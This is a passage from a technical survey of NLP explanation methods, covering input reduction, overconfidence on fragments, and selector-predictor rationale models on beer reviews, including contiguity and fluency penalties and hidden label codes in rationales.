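One cause is that single words often predict the label. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) studied this on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used LIME, which scores each word by repeatedly masking random parts of the text and recording how the classifier's confidence changes. When the highest-scoring word was on a standard list of positive words, the sentence was positive every time. When it was on the negative list, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time.

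Pham and colleagues conclude that one word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels. That figure may be too high, because only about 57% of the top words were on either list, and they seem to have assumed that the others predict the label equally well. They also used only sentences that the classifier labelled correctly even with the words shuffled, which favours sentences with a strong keyword. Still, a classifier can clearly label many SST-2 sentences correctly using words like "thrilling".

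Classifiers also keep their answers because they depend only weakly on word order. Deleting words breaks up the grammar, but a classifier that ignores word order loses only the deleted words. Pham and colleagues shuffled the words of one sentence in each example for six two-label tasks, using only examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly. In five of the tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed correct, and average confidence fell by only about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so 76% is about halfway between the original 100% and chance. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%. The models can therefore use word order, but most of the tasks can largely be done without it.

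Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair in MNLI, a more varied relative of SNLI, so that no word in either sentence kept its place. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of pairs it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. But a model that guessed among the three labels would also almost always be right at least once in 100 tries. It is more informative that, for pairs it had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. An older recurrent network labelled 84.2% correctly. The models were usually very confident on the versions they got right, so guessing is an unlikely explanation.

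Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly. Their accuracy was 58.1% and 37.8%. As in the input reduction study, choosing the examples this way guaranteed that the model would succeed on them, but not that people would.

The third cause is overconfidence. Training raises the probability of the correct label on each training text. These texts are all complete and have definite labels, so training doesn't teach the model to divide its probability evenly when the input is nonsense. The probabilities for a fragment still have to add up to 1, and one label can easily get most of the total.

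Feng and colleagues consider this the main cause, and their clearest example is a question about American football. In the paragraph the model is given, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. A person can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model still answers "Stanford University" with almost the same confidence. Further deletions leave "Where did practice Super?", and the model's confidence is still about 0.9. The later fragments result from the model's failure to lower its confidence when it lost the one word that distinguished the two answers.

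Longpre and colleagues dispute this account. If overconfidence were the main cause, models with more reliable confidence estimates should need longer fragments. They tested BERT and XLNet because earlier studies had found that pretrained language models estimate their confidence more reliably. The average SQuAD question still shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases.

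They also doubt that quirks of a single dataset explain the fragments. Models trained on other datasets did much better on fragments produced by a model trained on one dataset than on random fragments of the same length. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions. Some of them may therefore carry useful information that people can't recognize. The models may still be overconfident, because a real signal can be too weak to justify high confidence.

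### Training a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence directly. They collected reduced versions x̃ of all the training examples and continued training the models to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is the usual objective on complete examples. H is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability, so the second sum rewards uncertainty on fragments. The weight λ balances the two sums.

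| Task | Model accuracy, before → after (%) | Reduced length, before → after | Human accuracy on reduced inputs, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.3 → 5.0 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.5 → 2.2 | follows 27.7 → 32.4; neither 52.7 → 50.5; contradicts 60.6 → 63.9 |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Most readers would understand this, though it is ungrammatical. Longer fragments are easier to understand, so part of the improvement could come from length alone. But on SQuAD, the workers' preference for reduced inputs over random ones of equal length rose from 53.7% to 62.8%, so the choice of words seems to have improved too. On VQA, that preference hardly changed. Training instead on randomly shortened inputs did not lengthen the fragments.

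The models kept their accuracy on complete inputs, so they didn't need to be confident on fragments to do well on these tasks. But the training may hurt performance on other datasets. When Longpre and colleagues applied a simpler version of it to six question-answering datasets and tested the models on 12 others, F1 fell by an average of 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 1.1, although the effect varied a lot between datasets. This fits their suggestion that some odd fragments contain useful signals.

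Sinha and colleagues used a similar method against shuffled sentences. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one accepted shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third, so the trained model may have learned a default answer for scrambled text.

### Scores on text the classifier never learned to read

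A fragment is outside the training distribution if it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The usual complaint is that a fragment's odd form can lower the classifier's confidence by itself, as Carton and colleagues' results suggested. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this complaint needs a stronger basis. They think the cause of the drop in confidence is clear for a particular trained model, because removing the words changed its output.

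Hase and colleagues themselves object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model wasn't trained on fragments, so its output on them depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words, and "removing" the word means replacing it with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, yet the classifier's output on it affects every importance score.

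The method of removal also matters. When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SST-2 sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower if they cut the tokens out than if they left them in place and blocked the model from attending to them. The same words were missing in both cases, so the difference came from how the model handled the altered input.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the classifier on fragments as well as full texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but most of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. They then searched for good rationales by trying many random selections and keeping the best-scoring one. On SNLI, the ordinary BERT classifier gave these rationales an average sufficiency of −0.015, which looks perfect. For the classifier trained on fragments, the same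 kind of search reached 0.154, a worse score. Hase and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier reacts erratically to fragments, so a search can find some that push its confidence close to 1.

The change also affected comparisons between explanation methods. With the ordinary SNLI classifier, a gradient-guided search called Taylor Search scored 0.069 and LIME scored 0.200, so Taylor Search looked much better. With the classifier trained on fragments, the scores were 0.280 and 0.271, effectively a tie. But on the other four datasets in the main comparison, sufficiency under random search changed little, and on BoolQ it slightly improved. How much the objection matters therefore has to be checked for each dataset.

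Training on fragments produces a different classifier, so we can't use the new classifier's score to learn why the original made its decisions. To avoid this problem, Hase and colleagues recommend this training for the classifier that developers actually use. The objection is weaker for selector-predictor systems because the predictor already learns from selections, though the selector may then signal the label by its choice of tokens.

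### What newer models do with missing words

The models Feng and colleagues studied predate BERT, which is itself now old. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that large language models depend more on complete input, at least on harder tasks.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions stripped of certain kinds of words. The mildest filter removed articles, prepositions and other function words. A stricter one kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, which would reduce the theft sentence to selection A, "stole iPhone room". The next kept only nouns and numbers, and the strictest kept only the first 15 tokens of those. Accuracy fell even with the mildest filter and fell much further with the strictest, in the worst cases to single digits.

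The filters removed words by grammatical type without checking whether the model's answer stayed the same, whereas input reduction searches for a fragment that preserves the answer. Many of the questions also involved arithmetic or science, where a missing "not" or "each" can change the problem. The results show that these models often need function words, but for many questions a two-word fragment might still preserve the answer.

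Results on word order are mixed. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models given model-written reasoning with its words shuffled still scored between 62% and 90% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, but below 3% when random words replaced the originals. This may be weak evidence about ordinary inputs, such as questions, because finding an answer in finished reasoning is easier than working it out. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models represent the same sentence. Similarity fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when one model received the words in scrambled order, but only to 0.44 when it received a paraphrase. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer and more in deeper ones, so these models' representations do depend on word order, even if a given task doesn't require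 it.

Recent models are still overconfident. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that have no answer or leave out necessary details. Models trained to reason step by step were worse at declining to answer than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions with the correct option removed and "insufficient information" added. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option only 38.2% of the time. These questions are fluent, unlike the one-word input "did", but they test for the same problem of confidence in answers that the input doesn't support.

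### A poor model or a misleading score

Suppose a classifier gives theft a probability of 0.94 on the word "iPhone" alone. If, as in the earlier example, it predicts theft whenever an iPhone appears, the one-word rationale is faithful, even though the model is poor. But the classifier may instead rely on "stole" in full sentences, and be confident about "iPhone" only because it wasn't trained on one-word texts. Then the good sufficiency score is misleading, because the rationale doesn't describe how the classifier classified the original sentence.

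The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to change the full text while keeping it natural. "He bought an iPhone in the room" keeps the word "iPhone" but removes the theft. If the classifier still predicts theft, the problem is in the model. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the football question works the same way. If the answer changes to San Jose State, the model does use the team's name, and the fragments without it misrepresent how it answered the full question. If it still answers "Stanford University", the fragments have exposed a real fault. Unfamiliar input can't explain either result, because the edited question is still an ordinary one.

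Pham and colleagues ran a version of this test by swapping two nouns in otherwise intact sentences. In one task, the classifier had to judge whether a passage contained the answer to a question. It accepted "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" with a confidence of 0.99, although the passage was about a man named Phillips who managed the Apollo programme. On that task, 94% of correct predictions stayed the same after a swap. The figure for film reviews was 98%, but this is weaker evidence because swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism. So, at least for BERT and its close relatives, some of the insensitivity to sentence structure is not just a reaction to fragments.

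Retraining a model with different random starting weights also tests whether a fragment's success is an accident of those weights. If it is, the fragments found for a second model should contain different words. Longpre and colleagues found that fragments from models with different starting weights overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for random fragments. Chance alone can't explain that much agreement, though many individual fragments could still be accidents.

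Another test is to train a new classifier on the fragments alone and measure its accuracy on fragments from unseen texts. High accuracy would mean that the fragments contain real clues to the label, though not that the original classifier used them. Low accuracy would be less conclusive, because a dataset may still contain shortcuts when a model fails on partial inputs, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warn in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. A word might predict the label only in combination with something in the rest of the text, and a classifier trained on fragments would miss that pattern.

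## Beer reviews: a training penalty for gaps, and what it does not prevent

Selector-predictor systems train on their own selections, so the training objective can influence what kind of fragment the predictor receives. Lei and colleagues used an objective that discourages scattered words by penalizing the selector for every gap it leaves.

### The price of a gap

For a text x with the correct rating y, a mask z has this cost:

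cost = (prediction from the selected tokens − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The first term is the predictor's squared error. The second adds λ₁ for every selected token, which keeps rationales short. The third is the contiguity penalty, which adds λ₂ each time the mask switches between selected and unselected, because |z_t − z_(t−1)| is 1 at a switch and 0 otherwise.

A mask contains only ones and zeros, so training can't nudge it smoothly towards a better one. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few masks for each text, computed the cost of each, and shifted the selector's probabilities away from the expensive masks. The selector's gradient is the average over the samples of

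cost × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's weights.

In their beer-review experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The last column below uses that ratio for the sentence "He stole an iPhone in the room".

| Selection | Tokens | Switches | Penalty | Penalty if λ₂ = 2λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stole iPhone room | 3 | 5 | 3λ₁ + 5λ₂ | 13λ₁ |
| B: He stole an iPhone | 4 | 1 | 4λ₁ + λ₂ | 6λ₁ |
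| stole an iPhone | 3 | 2 | 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ | 7λ₁ |
| an iPhone | 2 | 2 | 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ | 6λ₁ |
| stole an | 2 | 2 | 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ | 6λ₁ |
| the whole sentence | 7 | 0 | 7λ₁ | 7λ₁ |

If A and B lead to the same prediction error, B has the lower training loss when λ₂/λ₁ is above 1/4. Lei and colleagues used a ratio of 2, eight times that threshold. But A would still have the lower loss if its squared error were far enough below B's. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the middle of the three values they tried, the difference would have to be more than 0.0021. For comparison, their network's mean squared error on full beer reviews was 0.0087.

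The ratio of λ₂ to λ₁ therefore determines how many extra words carry the same penalty as one gap. A gap between two selected words adds 2λ₂ to the penalty, because the mask switches off and on again. Filling a gap of g words adds gλ₁ instead. Filling gives the lower penalty when g is less than 2λ₂/λ₁, which is 4 at Lei and colleagues' ratio. So when the extra words make no difference to the prediction, the selector reduces its penalty by filling any gap of up to three words.

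The penalty doesn't depend on grammar. The phrase "an iPhone" and the fragment "stole an" receive the same penalty. "Stole an iPhone" receives a larger penalty than B only because B starts at the beginning of the text, where there is no earlier token to switch from. A rule that distinguished phrases from fragments would need some measure of which word sequences are normal, such as the language model that Sha and colleagues later added.

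### Precision on the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words each, from the website BeerAdvocate. The reviewers had rated aspects of each beer, such as its appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a system could predict the rating for smell from comments about appearance. To reduce this problem, they picked 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less closely related.

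Lei and colleagues tested their model on 994 reviews in which earlier researchers had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance (%) | Smell (%) | Palate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each token chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
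| Selector, tokens chosen in sequence | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

The last two rows compare two ways of building the mask. In the independent version, the probability of selecting a token depends on the text but not on the other selections. In the sequential version it also depends on the selections already made:

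p(z | x) = Π p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_(t−1))

Suppose a review contains two equally good phrases and the selector gives every word in them a probability of one half. A selector that chooses each word independently will usually take some words from each phrase, while a sequential selector, which tracks its earlier choices, can keep to one. Yet the sequential selector gained only 0.9 to 1.5 points. Lei and colleagues report that it learned faster but that the two finished with similar performance.

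Precision could hardly have shown a difference in fluency, though, because the annotators labelled whole sentences. Every token in the right sentence counts as correct, including "the" or a comma, so five scattered words from that sentence score the same as a five-word phrase. Lei and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which only λ₂ changes. Their results show that the selector usually finds the right sentence, but not how much the contiguity penalty contributed or how well the selections read.

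### Smoother training with the same penalty

Learning from sampled masks is slow and noisy. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the all-or-nothing draw with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each token:

1. The selector outputs two numbers that set the shape of a distribution between 0 and 1 (the Kumaraswamy distribution), and the system draws a value from it.
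2. The system stretches the range slightly, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. Any value below 0 becomes exactly 0, and any value above 1 becomes exactly 1.

The predictor receives each word's representation multiplied by the result. Many words get exactly 0, which removes them from the predictor's input, but the training algorithm can now compute how a small change in the selector would change the error.

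The contiguity penalty becomes the expected number of switches. If pᵢ is the probability that token i gets a value other than 0, and the draws are independent, the expected number of switches between neighbours is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ₊₁) + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ₊₁

If "stole" has a 0.9 probability of being selected and "an" has 0.2, the expected number of switches between them is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Raising the probability for "an" to 0.8 reduces the expected number to 0.26. The system can calculate this number directly from the probabilities, without needing a sample that includes "an".

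With the same share of words selected, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues' own version of Lei and colleagues' system reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. They used the same sentence labels, so these results are again evidence about finding the right sentence, not about fluency. HardKuma also makes highlights slightly harder to interpret. Any value above 0 counts as selected, so the predictor may have received a highlighted word at full strength or at a tenth of it.

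Later systems have kept the contiguity penalty. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, use it in PLMR, a system built on models such as BERT, and describe their constraints as those of most previous research:

λ₁ |α − share of tokens selected| + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Only the length term has changed, and it now penalizes the selector for missing a target share α. If α is 4/7, B meets the target exactly and A falls one token short, so B has a lower penalty than A on both terms for any positive λ₁ and λ₂.

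### Choosing the whole mask at once

Penalizing gaps during training discourages them but doesn't rule them out. Structured selection instead picks the best complete mask that meets a set of rules. The contiguous rule in Jain and colleagues' FRESH is a simple case, which allows only unbroken runs of k tokens.

A less strict rule could require exactly three tokens and subtract μ from a mask's total importance score for each switch. With the invented scores for the theft sentence, A gets 0.88 − 5μ, "stole an iPhone" gets 0.72 − 2μ and "He stole an" gets 0.47 − μ. A scores highest if μ is below about 0.053, "stole an iPhone" if μ is between about 0.053 and 0.25, and "He stole an" if μ is above 0.25. An algorithm can find the best mask exactly, without sampling. But a large μ still favours an incomplete phrase, because structured selection uses no more information about grammar than the training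 penalty does.

Structured selection is harder to combine with joint training. Bastings and colleagues point out that training such models requires either summing over the possible choices or going back to estimating gradients from samples. FRESH avoids this problem by training its parts separately.

### A comma for positive, a full stop for negative

All these methods control only the shape of a selection, so a selector and predictor trained together could still develop a code like the earlier one, in which "He" meant theft and "room" meant no theft.

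Take a beer review that calls the beer "pretty gross". Suppose the selector picks one comma from every positive review and one full stop from every negative one, and the predictor has learned which label each mark stands for.

The predictor is now as accurate as the selector's judgement of the full text. The rationale is also contiguous, because it is a single token. At λ₂ = 2λ₁, a full stop in the middle of the text incurs a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁, while "pretty gross" incurs 6λ₁. The objective therefore favours the full stop, even though a reader learns nothing about the beer from it.

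Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe the same punctuation code in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses the term "Trojan explanations" for rationales that carry this kind of hidden information.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *FR* how such a code can develop by accident. Early in training, the selector picks tokens almost at random, and it may pick a dash more often in negative reviews. The predictor learns that a dash means "negative", so its error falls whenever the selector picks a dash for a negative review, which trains the selector to do so more often. In one of the paper's examples, Lei and colleagues' system selects only "-" as its rationale when it correctly classifies a beer's aroma as negative.

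A code can also look like a sensible phrase. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' system on sentences about appearance and penalized it for selecting more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The system tended to select colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review that also praised the beer's "huge tan head". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to stand for positive and others for negative.

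Yu and colleagues call this a clue rather than proof. Some colours may really go with better ratings, but accuracy was only 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier that read everything, so the selections were not very useful as evidence. These colour words would score 100% on Lei and colleagues' precision measure because they come from sentences about appearance.

### Giving the leftover words to a third network

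Yu and colleagues set three conditions for a good rationale. The selected words R must be enough to predict the label Y. They must be few and mostly consecutive. And the remaining words Rᶜ must be clearly less useful:

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

Here H is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the words, and h is a positive margin. The punctuation code meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because "pretty gross" and all the other evidence are in the remaining words. If the selected words and the remaining words are each enough to identify the label, both uncertainties are 0, and 0 is not at least 0 + h.

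Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector now pays an extra penalty:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the predictor's error and L_c is the complement predictor's error. Suppose h is 0.5. With the punctuation code, both errors might be 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.5. If the selector instead selects the real evidence, the complement predictor no longer sees it, so L_c might rise to 0.6 and the penalty would fall to 0.

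Yu and colleagues also built a selector that receives a predicted label as extra input. The label improves accuracy but makes a code easier to learn, so this selector is a useful test of the remedy. The first two result columns are for full reviews with 10% of the words selected, and the last two are for sentences about appearance only, with about eight words selected.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy from the rationale (%) | Accuracy from the remaining words (%) |
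|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' system | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that receives a label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The results in the third row closely match what a code would produce. Accuracy is nearly that of a classifier reading the full reviews (87.6%), but precision is the lowest of the four rows. The words the selector left out still give 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the words left after random removal. The selector had therefore removed less of the evidence than random selection would. Adding the complement predictor largely corrected this but lowered accuracy by one to two points. It made much less difference to Lei and colleagues' original system, which may not have relied much on a code in these tests.

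Two people also tried to guess the sentiment from the unselected words. They said they couldn't tell for 54.0% of reviews with the corrected system and 43.5% with Lei and colleagues' system. The higher rate supports the remedy, but the test measures how much evidence the selector removed, not whether the predictor used it.

Chang and colleagues instead propose adding a second selector that searches texts of the opposite class for a rationale that looks like the real one. Almost any text contains a comma, so the second selector can easily copy a punctuation code, and the first selector gains nothing by using it. Words like "gross" are harder to copy because they are rare in positive reviews. Their proof assumes that words occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real text.

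### Codes hidden inside reasonable rationales

The complement predictor can check that the evidence is in the rationale, but not that the predictor uses it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) show the difference with a simple construction in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. A first classifier reads the full text. If it predicts "positive", the selector sends the first word, and if "negative", the first two. A second classifier learns to recover the label from the number of words. Every selection is contiguous, and many would be fluent.

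Adding the complement predictor would force the selector to include the real evidence in the rationale. But the selector could still include the one-word or two-word cue, and the predictor could use only that cue. The rationale would then look more convincing than before, even though the prediction still depended on the same hidden code. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if people understand how the selector chose the rationale.

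They tested how predictable two selectors, HardKuma and the system by Lei and colleagues, were on film-review sentences. They replaced one word at a time with a close synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. People checked 100 replacements and found that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the same rationale would still work in those 91.

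The rationale nevertheless changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for Lei and colleagues' system. For HardKuma, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

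These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they use a code. Most of the changed rationales differed by only one word, and a selector that picks real evidence could also switch between two equally good words. The user study was also small. The construction is the stronger argument, because it shows that inspecting the rationale alone cannot rule out a code.

### Remedies that change the predictor

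Liu and colleagues' system, FR, uses one shared network to represent text for both the selector and the predictor. The selector relies on that network to represent full texts well, which they argue prevents the predictor from specializing in meaningless tokens. Their proof assumes perfect training, so the experiment is more informative.

They first trained the selector to pick a review's first token for one label and leave it out for the other. They stopped this pretraining at different points, measured by how accurately the label could be predicted from whether the first token was picked. They then trained the whole system normally to rate palate.

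| How often the first token revealed the label | Lei and colleagues' system: accuracy (%) | its token F1 (%) | FR: accuracy (%) | its token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such pretraining | 90.0 | 65.5 | 89.7 | 67.0 |
| about 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| about 66% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| about 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

In the last row, the older system is more accurate than FR, but its rationales barely overlap with the words people marked, so accuracy can't be used to detect a code. FR is much more resistant, though its F1 still falls by 16 points. The researchers put the code in place at the start of the test, so the results don't show how often one develops in ordinary training.

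The problem seems to get worse with stronger language models. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Lei and colleagues' system with BERT to rate appearance. It reached 92.1% accuracy but a token F1 of only 20.5%. SPECTRA, which uses structured selection, had an F1 of 28.6% with BERT, so structure alone did not solve the problem.

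Their own system, DAR, adds a second predictor that learns from full texts and then stays fixed. The selector has to choose words that let this predictor find the label too. A code is unlikely to work on the second predictor, because that predictor never trained on the selector's choices. DAR's F1 was 72.8%, and its accuracy was 89.9%.

In a related test on hotel reviews, Lei and colleagues' predictor did well on its own rationales for cleanliness but classified every full review as negative. The predictor may have learned a code, but full reviews are also unfamiliar input for a predictor trained on fragments, just as fragments are for a classifier trained on full texts.

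Yuan and colleagues tried to count failures directly. They defined a failure as a correct prediction whose rationale overlapped little with the human one and contained many punctuation marks, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. With BERT in Lei and colleagues' system, 47.7% of test reviews were failures when the limits were set at no more than 20% overlap and at least 30% of selected tokens from these categories. The figure fell to 12.4% when at least half the tokens had to come from these categories.

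The lower figure is probably the better guide, because normal phrases contain many such words. They make up half the tokens in selection B ("He" and "an"). A contiguity penalty brings more of them into a rationale as a side effect of selecting connected text, so a high count isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

Removing a code doesn't make a rationale fluent either. For the review that Lei and colleagues' system explained with "-", FR selected "stale cereal grains dominate . hardly any other notes to". The selection has no gaps and contains the reason for the low rating, but it ends partway through its second sentence.

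## A language model as judge of fluency, and a five-point rating by people

A contiguity penalty treats every pair of neighbouring words alike, so it can close the gaps in a rationale and still leave it ending mid-phrase. Sha and colleagues wanted a training term that would keep "He stole" together more readily than a full stop and the "He" after it. Their system, InfoCal, measures fluency with a language model, a network that estimates how likely each word is to come next. They also asked people to rate the fluency of the results on a five-point scale.

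### The guider

InfoCal's selector and predictor work much like those in earlier systems. The selector produces mask values m_i close to 0 or 1. The predictor condenses the masked text into a vector (a list of numbers), which a final layer turns into a label.

Sha and colleagues added a guider, which reads the full text and produces its own vector for the same final layer. A fourth network, the discriminator, receives one vector at a time and learns to distinguish the guider's vectors from the predictor's. The selector and predictor train to make the vectors as hard as possible to tell apart. Unlike the predictor's error alone, a difference between the vectors can carry information about what the selection lacks, because the guider has read the words that the selector left out.

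The whole system minimizes

J = L_sp + L_guide + λ_g L_g + λ_mi L_mi + λ_ib L_ib + λ_lm L_lm

L_sp and L_guide are the errors of the predictor and the guider. L_g is low when the discriminator misclassifies the predictor's vectors as the guider's. L_mi limits how much detail the guider's vector can hold, and L_ib keeps the selection short. The last term, L_lm, encourages fluency.

### What a stretch of text costs

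The fluency term is

L_lm = −Σ m_(i−1) · log p(m_i x_i | x_<i)

where x_<i is all the text before token i, whether or not the selector picked it. Because of the factor m_(i−1), token i adds to the sum only if the selector picked the token before it. That leaves two cases:

- The selector also picks token i. The cost is −log p(x_i | x_<i), which is small if the language model gives that word a high probability.
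- The selector skips token i. Then m_i x_i is a blank, a vector of zeros, and the cost is minus the log of the probability of a blank.

In the second case a stretch of selected text has just ended, so this penalty applies once per stretch. The first word of a stretch adds no penalty, because the selector skipped the token before it.

An ordinary language model divides its probability among the words of its vocabulary, and a blank isn't one of them. *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* therefore describes a modified model that learns to tell the real next word from random words. It scores a candidate as

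p(m_i x_i | x_<i) = σ(h_iᵀ M (m_i e_i))

Here h_i represents the preceding text, e_i represents the word, M is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a blank, m_i is 0, so the score is σ(0) = 0.5. Every stop therefore incurs a penalty of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, whatever words surround it.

Suppose the theft sentence continues after "room", and the language model gives these invented scores: "stole" 0.80, "an" 0.95, "iPhone" 0.70, "in" 0.90, "the" 0.98 and "room" 0.92.

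| Selection | Stops | Cost of the stops | Cost of continuing | L_lm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stole iPhone room | 3 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| B: He stole an iPhone | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.32 |
| stole an iPhone | 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| stole an | 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| the whole sentence | 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The term is largest for A, as intended. But it is smaller for the broken phrase "stole an" than for "stole an iPhone", because adding a word to a stretch moves the stop without removing it. The selector can lower the term by joining two stretches. This subtracts 0.69 but adds the penalties for the skipped words and for the word after the gap, which previously had none. The term therefore falls when the scores of all those words multiply to more than 0.5. For the gap between "stole" and "iPhone", the product is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, so filling it lowers the term.

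This differs from the contiguity penalty, which makes every gap of the same length equally worth filling. Here a gap before a surprising word is more likely to stay open. Sha and colleagues also claim that the term discourages odd beginnings and endings. Their formula doesn't support this, since it adds no penalty for beginning a stretch and the same penalty wherever the stretch ends.

Words can also be easy to predict without belonging together. In a criminal case report, "He" may well be more predictable after a full stop than "stole" is after "He". The language model would then bind the full stop to "He" more tightly than "He" to "stole", which is the opposite of what Sha and colleagues wanted.

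The term's influence depends on the weights in the objective. For the beer reviews, λ_lm was 0.005, so each stop added 0.0035 to the training loss, while the length term added about 0.0021 per selected token. With these weights, filling a two-word gap raises the loss unless the extra words also lower it in some other way, for instance by improving the prediction. With Lei and colleagues' settings, filling any gap of up to three words reduced the penalty. These figures assume finished masks of ones and zeros. During training, mask values can lie in between, which makes the trade-off less sharp.

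### The language model reads more than the rationale

The language model scores each selected word given all the text before it in the original. It never scores "iPhone" as the word after "stole" in selection A, because "iPhone" begins a new stretch and carries no penalty. Measuring the fluency of the rationale as a reader sees it would require p(iPhone | stole) and p(room | stole iPhone). Computing these would mean deleting the skipped words instead of blanking them out, which is harder to combine with mask values that change gradually during training.

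The difference also matters when the selected words are consecutive. In "He found an iPhone in the room and stole it", a language model that has read the whole sentence should find "it" easy to predict. "Stole it" would therefore score well for fluency, but someone who sees only those two words can't tell what he stole.

Sha and colleagues trained the language model on texts from each task, so it measures fluency against what is normal in those texts. One beer review begins "clear copper colored brew , medium cream colored head", which has no verb, but a model trained on thousands of such reviews will treat it as ordinary. Criminal case reports are full of stock sentences about witness statements and inspection records, which are fluent and predictable but contain little information about the charge.

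The language model was also less accurate on the social media posts in HateXplain than on beer reviews. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, was 165 on the posts and 44 on the reviews.

### What the theorem needs

Sha and colleagues support the term with a theorem: for the same number of selected tokens, L_lm is lower if they are consecutive. They state two conditions:

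1. Every mask value is very close to 0 or 1.
2. The language model gives all blanks nearly the same probability.

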